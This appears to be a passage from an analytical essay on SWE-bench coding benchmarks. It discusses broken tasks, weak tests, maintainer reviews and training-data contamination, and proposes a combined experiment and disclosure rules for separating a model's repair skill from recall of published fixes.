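The best score had meanwhile risen to 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. The agent review leaves about 170 broken tasks that a good fix might fail. If all of them had been impossible, no model could have passed more than 561 tasks, or 76.7%. The best model must therefore have passed at least 26 of them, and more if it failed any sound tasks. The engineers' figures give about 180 such tasks and a minimum of 36.

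A model that scores 80.3% might therefore be able to fix more or less than 80% of the reported problems from their descriptions. Unless the reviewers were too strict, it must have passed some tasks by guessing the missing details, remembering them or looking them up. It could look them up because SWE-bench Pro's standard images contained the fixes (see the previous section). The score also omits correct patches that the tests rejected.

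When Dan and colleagues later repaired the benchmark, they changed or dropped 480 of the 731 tasks. In 247 of these, the main fault was in the grading software or the environment. In 141, or 19% of the benchmark, the main fault was an unstated requirement. For example, one test required an app to be listed as `Sample`, although two agents that followed the instructions reported `Sample.app`.

The team usually repaired such a task by adding the missing detail to the instructions. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch, then had to solve it from the new text. Claude Opus 5's score of 99.4% on the repaired set should therefore not depend on knowing unstated details.

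### Issues that contain the fix

Some issues contain the answer. One SymPy issue in the original SWE-bench data set includes the exact code needed to fix it. A model can copy such a fix without having seen it in training, so the pass raises the score but isn't evidence of recall.

In 2024, Aleithan and colleagues removed these passes, along with those that relied on weak tests, and reported that the resolve rate of SWE-agent with GPT-4 fell from 12.47% to 3.97%. The true drop is smaller, because the 12.47% figure counts 286 passes and the researchers examined only 251 of them, a rate of 10.94%. Those were the passes for which logs confirmed that every test had passed. The paper also gives a corrected rate of 5.49%, which counts the 35 unexamined passes as correct.

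Brand and Denain think it is fair to use a fix suggested in the issue, so they would presumably remove only the 78 passes with weak tests. That would leave a resolve rate of 7.5%.

At least one of the study's judgements also looks mistaken. In a Django task about reversing an ordered set, Aleithan and colleagues count the agent's patch as wrong because it reverses a dictionary's keys, while the gold patch reverses the whole dictionary. But reversing a dictionary in Python produces its keys in reverse order, so the two patches as described give the same result.

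Claims that an issue reveals the fix are often disputed. Dan and colleagues' engineers rejected the auditors' complaints about 45 SWE-bench Pro tasks, and 26 of those complaints were about leaked solutions. But the engineers agreed that some instructions revealed too much, including one that specified which block of code to update in which function.

### Stronger tests and the wrong patches they catch

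SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed in the original pull request. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran each project's entire test suite on the passing patches of three agents on Verified, including OpenHands, in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* On average, 7.8% of the patches failed other tests.

They then had a language model write tests that would pass with the gold patch and fail with the agent's, or the reverse. These tests revealed different behaviour in 29.6% of the passing patches. The researchers read 77 of these patches and judged 22 certainly wrong and four correct, but could not decide on the other 51. When an issue doesn't specify the right behaviour, a difference from the gold patch can't show that the agent made a mistake.

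Later systems generate stronger tests for each task. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write tests for previously untested code near each fix. The models then wrote plausible but wrong patches, and new tests to reject them. The stronger tests rejected 19.78% of the previously passing patches from the top 30 agents on Verified.

Yu and colleagues' main example, `django-10973`, shows how hard it is to strengthen tests fairly. Django has to pass a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The gold patch converts the password to text first, and the new test checks for this conversion by using a number as the password. Twenty-five patches fail because they don't convert it. That is a real weakness in those patches, but the issue, as Yu and colleagues summarize it, never mentions numeric passwords. A model that remembered the gold patch would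 have an advantage on the stronger test that it didn't have on the original one.

Yu and colleagues try to avoid this problem by having a model identify and generalize tests that depend too closely on the gold patch. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *TestJack* that the resulting tests can still penalize choices that the task leaves open. In their system, an AI auditor starts from the task description and looks for requirements that an agent's passing patch may have missed. A new test counts against the agent's patch only if it checks such a requirement, the gold patch passes it and the agent's patch fails it. A second model then reviews the test, without relying on the gold patch to determine what the task requires.

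| Study | Agents | Passing patches judged wrong | Resolve rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleithan and colleagues, weak tests only | SWE-agent with GPT-4, full set | 31.1% | 10.9% → 7.5% |
| Wang and colleagues, all developer tests | Three agents, Verified | 7.8% | Average drop of 4.5 points |
| Yu and colleagues | Top 30 agents, Verified | 19.8% | Leader 78.8% → 62.2% |
| Yao and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Verified | 7.6% | 80.5% → 74.4% |
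| Yao and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, SWE-bench Pro | 29.2% | 51.4% → 36.4% |

Yao and colleagues rejected a much smaller share of passing patches on Verified than Yu and colleagues did. GPT-5.6 Sol is newer than the agents in the earlier study and may write better patches, but stricter rules about what counts as a requirement would also lower the share rejected.

Wrong patches can also pass tests written from scratch. On DeepSWE, the set of newly written tasks discussed earlier, Yao and colleagues rejected 43.5% of passing patches, which lowered the overall resolve rate from 45.7% to 25.8%.

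Weak tests don't seem to explain much of the gain over time on Verified. SWE-agent with GPT-4 passed 22.4% of the tasks, or 17.4% without the patches that Aleithan and colleagues judged wrong or incomplete. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 80.5%, or 74.4% after a similar correction. The corrections reduce the gain only from 58.1 points to 57.0. The comparison is rough because people reviewed the older patches and an AI system audited the newer ones, but even a much larger correction for GPT-5.6 Sol would leave most of the gain.

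### Maintainers' reviews of passing patches

A project can refuse a patch even if it fixes the bug. METR had four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest review 265 passing patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them.

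METR therefore expressed the models' results relative to the human rate. On this scale, the maintainers' scores were about 24 points lower than the test scores, and about half of the passing patches would not be merged. Some failed to fix the problem or broke other code, but maintainers rejected others because they were verbose or did not follow the project's conventions. METR cautions that the agents had no chance to respond to feedback, as human contributors normally do.

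The maintainers accepted the models' patches only about half as often as the original fixes, which is also indirect evidence that the models weren't mostly reproducing those fixes. If they had been, the maintainers should have accepted both about equally often. Copies could make up at most about half of the passing patches, and only if the maintainers rejected every patch that wasn't a copy. The true share is probably much lower, since the maintainers surely accepted some patches that the models had written themselves.

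METR found weaker evidence that models are also improving more slowly by this standard. The maintainers' scores rose more slowly than the test scores, by 9.6 points a year (standard error 5.5). When METR included only models that led the field at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1).

*SWE-Gate* (2026) replaces human review with tests for the kinds of constraints reviewers impose. The agents were told about the constraints in advance, so unstated requirements can't explain why 221 of the 644 patches that passed the functional tests (34.3%) broke at least one constraint.

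### Score levels and evidence of recall

Strict tests lower scores and weak tests raise them, and both effects can be large. The agent Trae, running ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-Code model, scored 78.8% on Verified. With Yu and colleagues' stronger tests, it scored 62.2%. If every patch that passed Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests counted, it would score 87.8%. The two adjustments might largely cancel out, but nobody has applied both to the same patches.

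Their effects on the evidence for recall don't cancel. How strongly a pass suggests that the model remembered the fix depends on how likely it was to pass anyway:

strength of evidence = chance of passing with the fix remembered ÷ chance of passing without it.

Suppose a model always passes when it remembers the fix, and that before seeing the result we think there is an 18% chance it remembers this one. On an ordinary task that it would pass 88% of the time without memory, remembering the fix makes a pass 1.14 times as likely, so a pass raises our estimate only to 20%. If the tests require an arbitrary name that it would guess one time in ten, remembering the fix makes a pass 10 times as likely, and a pass raises the estimate to 69%. A pass is weaker evidence of memory when the tests are weak or the issue contains the fix, because the model can then pass more easily without remembering anything.

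Failing a task with unstated details suggests that a model either didn't remember those details or didn't use them. The top 30 submissions passed only 31% of the flagged tasks, so they used a complete memory of the fix on at most about that share. Of these submissions, GPT-5.2 in mini-SWE-agent had the most rejected patches that passed once the tests were loosened, with 60. On those tasks it seems to have written its own fix without knowing the unstated detail, even though OpenAI had found signs that the same model remembered other tasks.

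The newest models pass most of the 117 tasks that Aggarwal and Hu flagged. Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 Verified tasks in Vals AI's run, so it passed at least 102 of the flagged ones (87%), whereas the top 30 submissions passed an average of 36. Overall, it passed about 113 more tasks than their average, and flagged tasks account for 66 to 81 of that difference. More than half of the rise from about 74% to 97% therefore comes from tasks on which a reasonable fix could fail.

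This could mean that newer models remember more of the fixes, or that they are better at predicting what a project's developers would do. Aggarwal and Hu's judges couldn't see the repository, where existing code may settle a detail that the issue leaves open. They also flagged tasks where just one reasonable fix would fail the tests, so a model could pass some of these tasks by making the most common choice.

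Memory alone can't explain such high scores. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.2% in Vals AI's run but only 80.5% in Yao and colleagues' runs, apparently in the same scaffold. The model's training was the same, so the difference must come from how it was run. Yao and colleagues used medium reasoning effort, and the agents may have had different access to published fixes. More reasoning can help a model work out what the developers wanted, but it also gives the model more chance to recall a detail, as GPT-5.2 did with `edit_only`.

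## An experiment that would separate repair skill from recall

Each control described so far removes one advantage and leaves others in place. Each also changes something else that can move the score.

| Control | What it removes | What it leaves | Confound it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh tasks | Instance recall | Repository familiarity, answer lookup | The new tasks may be harder or easier |
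| Renamed repository | Much of the familiarity, some cues for recall | Answer lookup, recall triggered by the structure of the code | Worse names, translation errors |
| No later history, no web | Answer lookup | Instance recall, familiarity | Lost legitimate context, tests that need the network |
| Tests that accept any correct fix | The reward for knowing unstated details | Every other advantage | Looser tests may pass wrong fixes |
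| Memorization screen | Tasks with visible recall | Recall in the model's own words | The remaining tasks may differ in difficulty |

Blocking access to the published fix can also hinder or penalize legitimate work. In *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026), agents had no web access, so they could not open the pages or images that some issues link to. Where the researchers could not disable `git log` and `git show`, they counted any passing run that used either command as a failure. That rule also fails an agent that read only the history from before the bug report. Some tests also need network access. Gupta and colleagues note that certain tasks from the Requests library fail intermittently because their tests contact outside web addresses that do not always respond.

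A date split can also hide an effect of memory. *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (2026) compared results on compiler bugs fixed before and after each model's release. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on the later bugs, but this doesn't rule out an effect of memory. Experts rejected every passing patch that mini-SWE-agent had produced, and the later bugs included few medium or hard ones, so weak tests and easier tasks could have hidden the effect.

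### The combined design

A better experiment would apply the controls together. It would run one model with the same budget in two scaffolds: a minimal one, such as mini-SWE-agent, and a full one with search tools, an editor and a way of choosing between patches. Existing scaffold comparisons did not separate old tasks from fresh ones. The closest experiment, SchrodingerRepo, crossed old and fresh tasks with original and renamed repositories but kept the scaffold fixed.

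1. *Tasks.* The old tasks come from SWE-bench Verified and the fresh ones from the same projects, after the model's training data ends. Each fresh task is matched with an old one of similar difficulty.
2. *Names.* Every task exists in an original and a renamed version, with synonyms as the new names so that they keep their meaning.
3. *Access.* The agent can read the project's history up to the bug report but nothing later, and has no web access.
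4. *Grading.* Engineers who have not seen the gold patch write their own fixes, and the tests must accept all the correct ones and reject known wrong ones.
5. *Freezing.* The researchers fix both scaffolds before anyone looks at the fresh tasks.

To match the two sets on difficulty, the same rater should judge both. In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on 1,699 human difficulty ratings, and it correctly labeled 75.3% of test tasks as easy, medium or hard. If researchers used this model, about a quarter of the labels would be wrong, so they should also match the sets on the size of the gold patch and the number of files it changes.

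The graders also need checking, because a gold patch can fail in a new environment. Adkins and Trapaidze (2026) tested this in *The Recall Trap* on a benchmark in four languages, and 36 of the first 303 gold patches failed. The causes included a dead download site, builds that ran out of memory and a grader that ignored passing tests. Adkins and Trapaidze repaired what they could without changing the grader and excluded the other 23 tasks before comparing any results.

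Freezing the scaffold matters because its developers may have tuned it on the old tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists prompt libraries and repeated development cycles among the places public benchmark material can end up. A prompt adjusted over months of SWE-bench Verified runs may suit those 500 tasks better than others, even if the model has memorized none of them.

The quantity of interest is

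D = (full − minimal, old tasks) − (full − minimal, fresh tasks).

If D is positive, the full scaffold helps more on tasks the model may have seen. It may help the model use fixes it half remembers, or its developers may have tuned it to those tasks. If D is zero, the whole gain carries over to fresh tasks, as it should if the scaffold helps the model apply repair skill. The model may still remember some fixes when D is zero, because memory that raises both scaffolds' scores equally cancels out.

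A negative D means that the scaffold helps more on fresh tasks. This is plausible, since a search tool adds little on old tasks if the model has memorized which file to change. A negative D can also be an artefact, because if the minimal scaffold already passes 95% of the old tasks, the full one has almost no room to improve there. Researchers should therefore choose tasks that the model passes about half the time, or compare gains in log-odds as well.

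The same design can also compare two models in one scaffold, with "newer" and "older" in place of "full" and "minimal", provided the fresh tasks postdate both models' training data. Scaffolds explain little of the recent rise in scores, so comparing models now matters more than comparing scaffolds.

### An invented example

All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Tasks and names | Minimal scaffold | Full scaffold | Gain |
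|---|---|---|---|
| Old, original names | 60% | 72% | 12 |
| Fresh, original names | 45% | 53% | 8 |
| Old, renamed | 54% | 63% | 9 |
| Fresh, renamed | 43% | 51% | 8 |

With the original names, D is 12 − 8 = 4 points, so two thirds of the scaffold's gain on old tasks also appears on fresh ones. With the new names, D is 9 − 8 = 1 point. Three of the four extra points depend on the original names, which suggests that the full scaffold helped the model use recalled information about the repository or the fix. The remaining point could come from memory that survives renaming, from tuning or from imperfect matching.

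The 15-point gap between old and fresh tasks in the minimal scaffold is harder to interpret than D, because any error in matching the tasks affects the gap directly. If the fresh tasks are slightly too hard, both scaffolds score lower on them, and much of the error cancels in D.

### How many tasks the experiment needs

If each of the four scores behind D came from its own independent sample of n tasks, the standard error would be

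SE = √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) + p₃(1 − p₃) + p₄(1 − p₄)) ÷ n],

where p₁ to p₄ are the four resolve rates. For the top half of the invented table, the sum is 0.24 + 0.20 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.94. With 110 tasks per sample, the number of fresh tasks in SchrodingerRepo, the standard error is 9.2 points. With 500, the size of Verified, it is 4.3 points. The 95% margins are about 18 and 8.5 points, so neither experiment could tell a D of 4 from zero. Using 500 old tasks and 110 fresh ones gives a standard error of 7.3 points, because the smaller set contributes most of the uncertainty.

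Running the same tasks in both scaffolds helps a great deal. Tasks that both scaffolds pass, or both fail, then say nothing about the difference, and only the tasks on which they disagree add noise. If the full scaffold alone passes b tasks and the minimal one alone passes c, the standard error of the gain is

√(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n.

Adkins and Trapaidze gave GPT-5.6 Sol twelve retrieved pieces of code for each Verified task and asked for a patch in one attempt, without tools. The model resolved 196 tasks when every piece came from a different file and 234 when a file could supply several. It resolved 73 tasks only in the second condition and 35 only in the first. Because both conditions used the same 500 tasks, the paired standard error of the 7.6-point gain is 2.1 points. Two independent samples of 500 would have given a standard error of 3.1 points, and matching the paired precision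 would have required samples about 2.3 times as large.

In the invented example, suppose the scaffolds disagree on 28% of the tasks in each set. Pairing their results by task then reduces the standard error of D from 9.2 to 7.0 points with 110 tasks per set, and from 4.3 to 3.3 with 500. Reducing it to 2 points would take about 1,350 tasks per set with pairing, or about 2,350 without. The old and fresh sets contain different tasks, so results can't be paired across them. Each renamed task can be paired with its original, which makes the effect of renaming on D easier to measure than D itself.

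Even these figures are optimistic, because bugs in the same project resemble each other. When Adkins and Trapaidze allowed for this by resampling whole projects, the 95% interval for their gain ran from 0.8 to 13.1 points, about as wide as if they had not paired the tasks. Nearly half of Verified's 500 tasks come from Django, so they provide less information than 500 unrelated tasks would.

Repeating the runs reduces another part of the error. In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) ran each of 78 experimental conditions with three random seeds, and the scores within a condition had a median standard deviation of 1.2 points. D combines four scores, so its standard deviation would typically be about 2.4 points for single runs and 1.4 for averages of three. More runs cannot make up for having few tasks, though, and fresh tasks are scarce. Liang and colleagues' set of newer issues from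 the SWE-bench projects had 217. With that many tasks, D would have to be about 14 points for the paired experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

### Controlling what the model has seen

Researchers who train the model themselves can avoid matching. They would randomly split the old tasks into two halves and train two copies of an open model in the same way, except that each copy would get the issues and fixes from a different half. Each task would then have one score from the copy trained on its fix and one from the other copy. The difference between the scores is the effect of exposure, and difficulty cannot explain it because both copies attempt the same tasks. Running both copies in both scaffolds gives a version of D that needs no fresh tasks.

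The form of exposure also matters. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) distinguishes training on exact copies of test items, on items with the same meaning, and on other items from the same distribution, such as another random part of the benchmark. For SWE-bench, these could be the gold patch, a blog post explaining the same fix, and other bugs from the same projects. Another pair of model copies, one trained with the 12 projects' code and one without it, would measure the effect of repository familiarity.

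Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, ran the closest experiment with deliberately leaked tasks, although it did not use coding agents. They fine-tuned Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose training data are public, on half of a benchmark and tested it on both halves. On MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, training on exact copies raised accuracy by 17 points on the seen half and 2 on the unseen half. Training on reworded equivalents raised it by 9 points on the seen half and 7 on the unseen half. On MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. Scores on related benchmarks mostly stayed the same.

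The gains on unseen items complicate any test that relies on fresh tasks. A model trained on many SWE-bench tasks may also improve on new tasks built in the same way without getting better at other repairs. D could then be zero even though the skill is narrow. The combined design should therefore include some tasks of a different kind, such as the changes that Vrdoljak and colleagues had engineers write from scratch, with graders based on the specification.

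Exposure does not always raise scores. *Contamination Means Overestimation?* (2025) reports that adding coding problems and their solutions to GPT-2's pre-training data did not significantly improve its scores after fine-tuning on a large amount of task data. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, but the result shows why a leak just before testing may exaggerate the effect of one early in training. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) describes a more realistic set-up, in which models with and without injected test items train on more than 23 billion further tokens. It then compares the models before and after post-training, the later stage that uses fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

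### Training on one repository

Two experiments have varied a coding agent's familiarity with a particular project. In *SWE-smith*, Yang and colleagues created 1,276 bugs in a version of SymPy from just before 2022, using automatic edits such as deleting a condition or changing an operator. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 700 successful repairs of these bugs and a second copy on 700 repairs from 100 other projects. On 22 SymPy tasks from 2022 or later, the SymPy-trained model resolved 21.2% and the other 13.6%. A 32-billion-parameter agent went from 33.3% to 42.4% after extra SymPy training, but the model it was compared with got no extra training of any kind.

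The design is good because the training code predates the test fixes, so training can add only familiarity or general practice. But there are only 22 tasks, and each gain amounts to about two of them.

Shen and colleagues did this on a larger scale. They had a stronger model make changes starting from randomly chosen functions in Django, then trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 8,000 records of that work. The trained model resolved 52.2% of the 231 Django tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 45.6% for a model trained on 10,000 records from other projects. For SymPy, the figures were 51.1% and 48.9%.

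Those gains are probably overstated, because the team trained specialists on unfiltered data and on data filtered in two different ways, then picked the best version for each project using the same test tasks it reported scores on. Without filtering, the Django specialist still beat the generalist by 4.3 points, with a score of 49.9%, but the SymPy specialist fell behind the generalist, with 46.7%.

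The experiment may also fail to separate familiarity with the code from memory of the fixes. Shen and colleagues state that the training data contain nothing about the benchmark's issues or solutions. But they took each project's code at five dates between its earliest and latest Verified task, and the later versions normally include the fixes for earlier tasks. A model trained on those later versions saw the repaired code, even if the data didn't describe the bug.

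If the Django figures are roughly right, specialist training adds 4 to 7 points on Django tasks, or 2 to 3 points on Verified as a whole. This is much smaller than the gain from general training, which raised the main *SWE-smith* agent from 6.8% to 40.2% on Verified. That training used only repairs from projects outside the 12 in SWE-bench, so the agent did not learn the benchmark's repositories from the added data. However, the original model may have memorized some fixes during its earlier training, and learning to work as an agent could have helped it use them, just as a scaffold can. Ruling this out would require a model trained without any data from the 12 projects.

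### Splitting the existing tasks

Most researchers cannot train a model for this, but they can divide the old tasks into those a model is more and less likely to remember, for example by using recall scores from probes like OpenAI's automated questioner. The tasks with the strongest recall may also have the shortest fixes, so researchers have to compare high-recall and low-recall tasks of similar length and difficulty.

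*BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) instead uses project history to classify tasks as exposed or clean. It assumes that training data usually contain a recent copy of each project. A task counts as exposed if its fix was still in the code when the model's training data ended, and as clean if edits had removed or replaced the fix by then. Before applying this rule, it tests whether the model has learned the project's code by having the model complete repeated but hard-to-guess snippets. On three open models with known training data, the method separated exposed from clean tasks well.

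For Claude Sonnet 4, 326 SWE-bench Verified tasks are exposed and 174 are clean. Subtracting the clean results from the totals gives resolve rates for both groups in six scaffolds.

| Scaffold, all with Claude Sonnet 4 | Exposed tasks | Clean tasks |
|---|---|---|
| EPAM | 80.4% | 70.1% |
| Lingxi | 77.6% | 69.0% |
| Refact | 77.3% | 69.0% |
| Tools | 76.1% | 65.5% |
| OpenHands | 74.8% | 62.1% |
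| Moatless | 74.2% | 64.4% |

EPAM's lead over OpenHands is 5.5 points on exposed tasks and 8.0 on clean ones, so D is −2.5 points. D is −0.3 when EPAM is compared with the entry called Tools. The standard error is about 6 points without pairing, so both values are compatible with zero and with a moderate effect in either direction. Neither value suggests that the better scaffold's lead came from remembered fixes.

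Every scaffold scored lower on clean tasks, partly because those tasks were harder. Reviewers had estimated that 14% of the clean tasks would take one to four hours, compared with 5% of the exposed ones. If the exposed tasks had the same mix of difficulty as the clean ones, EPAM's gap would shrink from 10.3 to 6.2 points. Some tasks labeled clean may also have been exposed, because a fix that later disappeared from the project can remain in older copies and in SWE-bench's own public data.

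Wu and colleagues also found that models scored 42.5% lower on clean tasks than overall in 2023, in relative terms, and 5.2% lower in 2025. If memory of these fixes had driven the rise in scores, the gap should have grown. The clean tasks were harder, which probably hurt the weak early models most and would exaggerate the narrowing, but it is hard to see how this could have turned a growing gap into a shrinking one.

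Popularity is a cruder guide. Adkins and Trapaidze tested whether their retrieval effect was larger in projects with more GitHub stars, which models have presumably seen more often. The rank correlation was only +0.12. The effect was 9 points for Astropy, which has about 4,000 stars, and 10 points for scikit-learn, which has about 60,000. They call this a check, not a proof, because every project in Verified is popular. With only 12 projects, the result is also consistent with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.5 and +0.65. The test measured the benefit of one retrieval setting, so it provides little evidence about how much memory raises scores overall.

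Splitting tasks by date is the simplest option, but it requires a check for drift in difficulty. *SWE-rebench* (2025) compared models on tasks from January 2025 and from March and April 2025. If a model has seen neither set, any difference between its two scores must come from difficulty or chance. Researchers can use the size of that difference as a baseline for judging the gap in scores between old and fresh tasks.

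### What a published score should disclose

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Evaluators would publish each score with an account of how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated details its tests require, what the evaluator did to limit leakage, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, they would publish a second score for that part.

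Ganhotra wants the same for companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on Expert-SWE, an internal benchmark, against 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but did not describe the tasks or how anyone had checked them. Public audits can also be incomplete. OpenAI reported how many SWE-bench Pro tasks it judged broken but did not publish the label for each task, so nobody else can recalculate a score with the broken tasks excluded.

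Evaluators should publish the exact model version, the scaffold, the budget, the network rules and the result of every attempt on every task so that outsiders can audit the run. They could then compare two systems task by task and calculate the uncertainty themselves. Logs also help expose mistakes. An early draft by Adkins and Trapaidze reported an 18.2-point gain from their retrieval setting with an agent. The transcripts then showed that a launch script had used a different Claude model in each condition. With the same model in both, the difference was −1.4 points and not statistically significant.

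AI companies have the training data, so they could settle some questions that outsiders can only answer with estimates. For each benchmark task, a company could report how many copies of the issue, the fix and later versions of the repaired file were in the data. It could also break down the score by how similar the tasks are to the training data. *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing* (2026) did this for an openly described training set. The researchers removed the benchmark's repositories, identical files and close textual matches from the set, then divided the SWE-bench Verified tasks into fifths by their similarity to the remaining data. They concluded that generalization explained the gains better than contamination did.

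Searching for matching text would still miss many reworded duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues tested filters that several AI developers have described on the reworded duplicates they had found, and no single method removed more than 6.5% of them. A search can find exact copies, however, if the training data is available to search. In Olmo 3's public reinforcement learning data, the same team found at least 49.5% of the test set of a logic benchmark on which Olmo's developers had reported results. The developers have since corrected the error.

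Companies could also report how often they used SWE-bench to choose between versions of a model, and whether their reinforcement learning included tasks from the benchmark's 12 projects. A company would reveal the most by training two smaller models on its usual data, one with those projects and one without, and publishing both scores.
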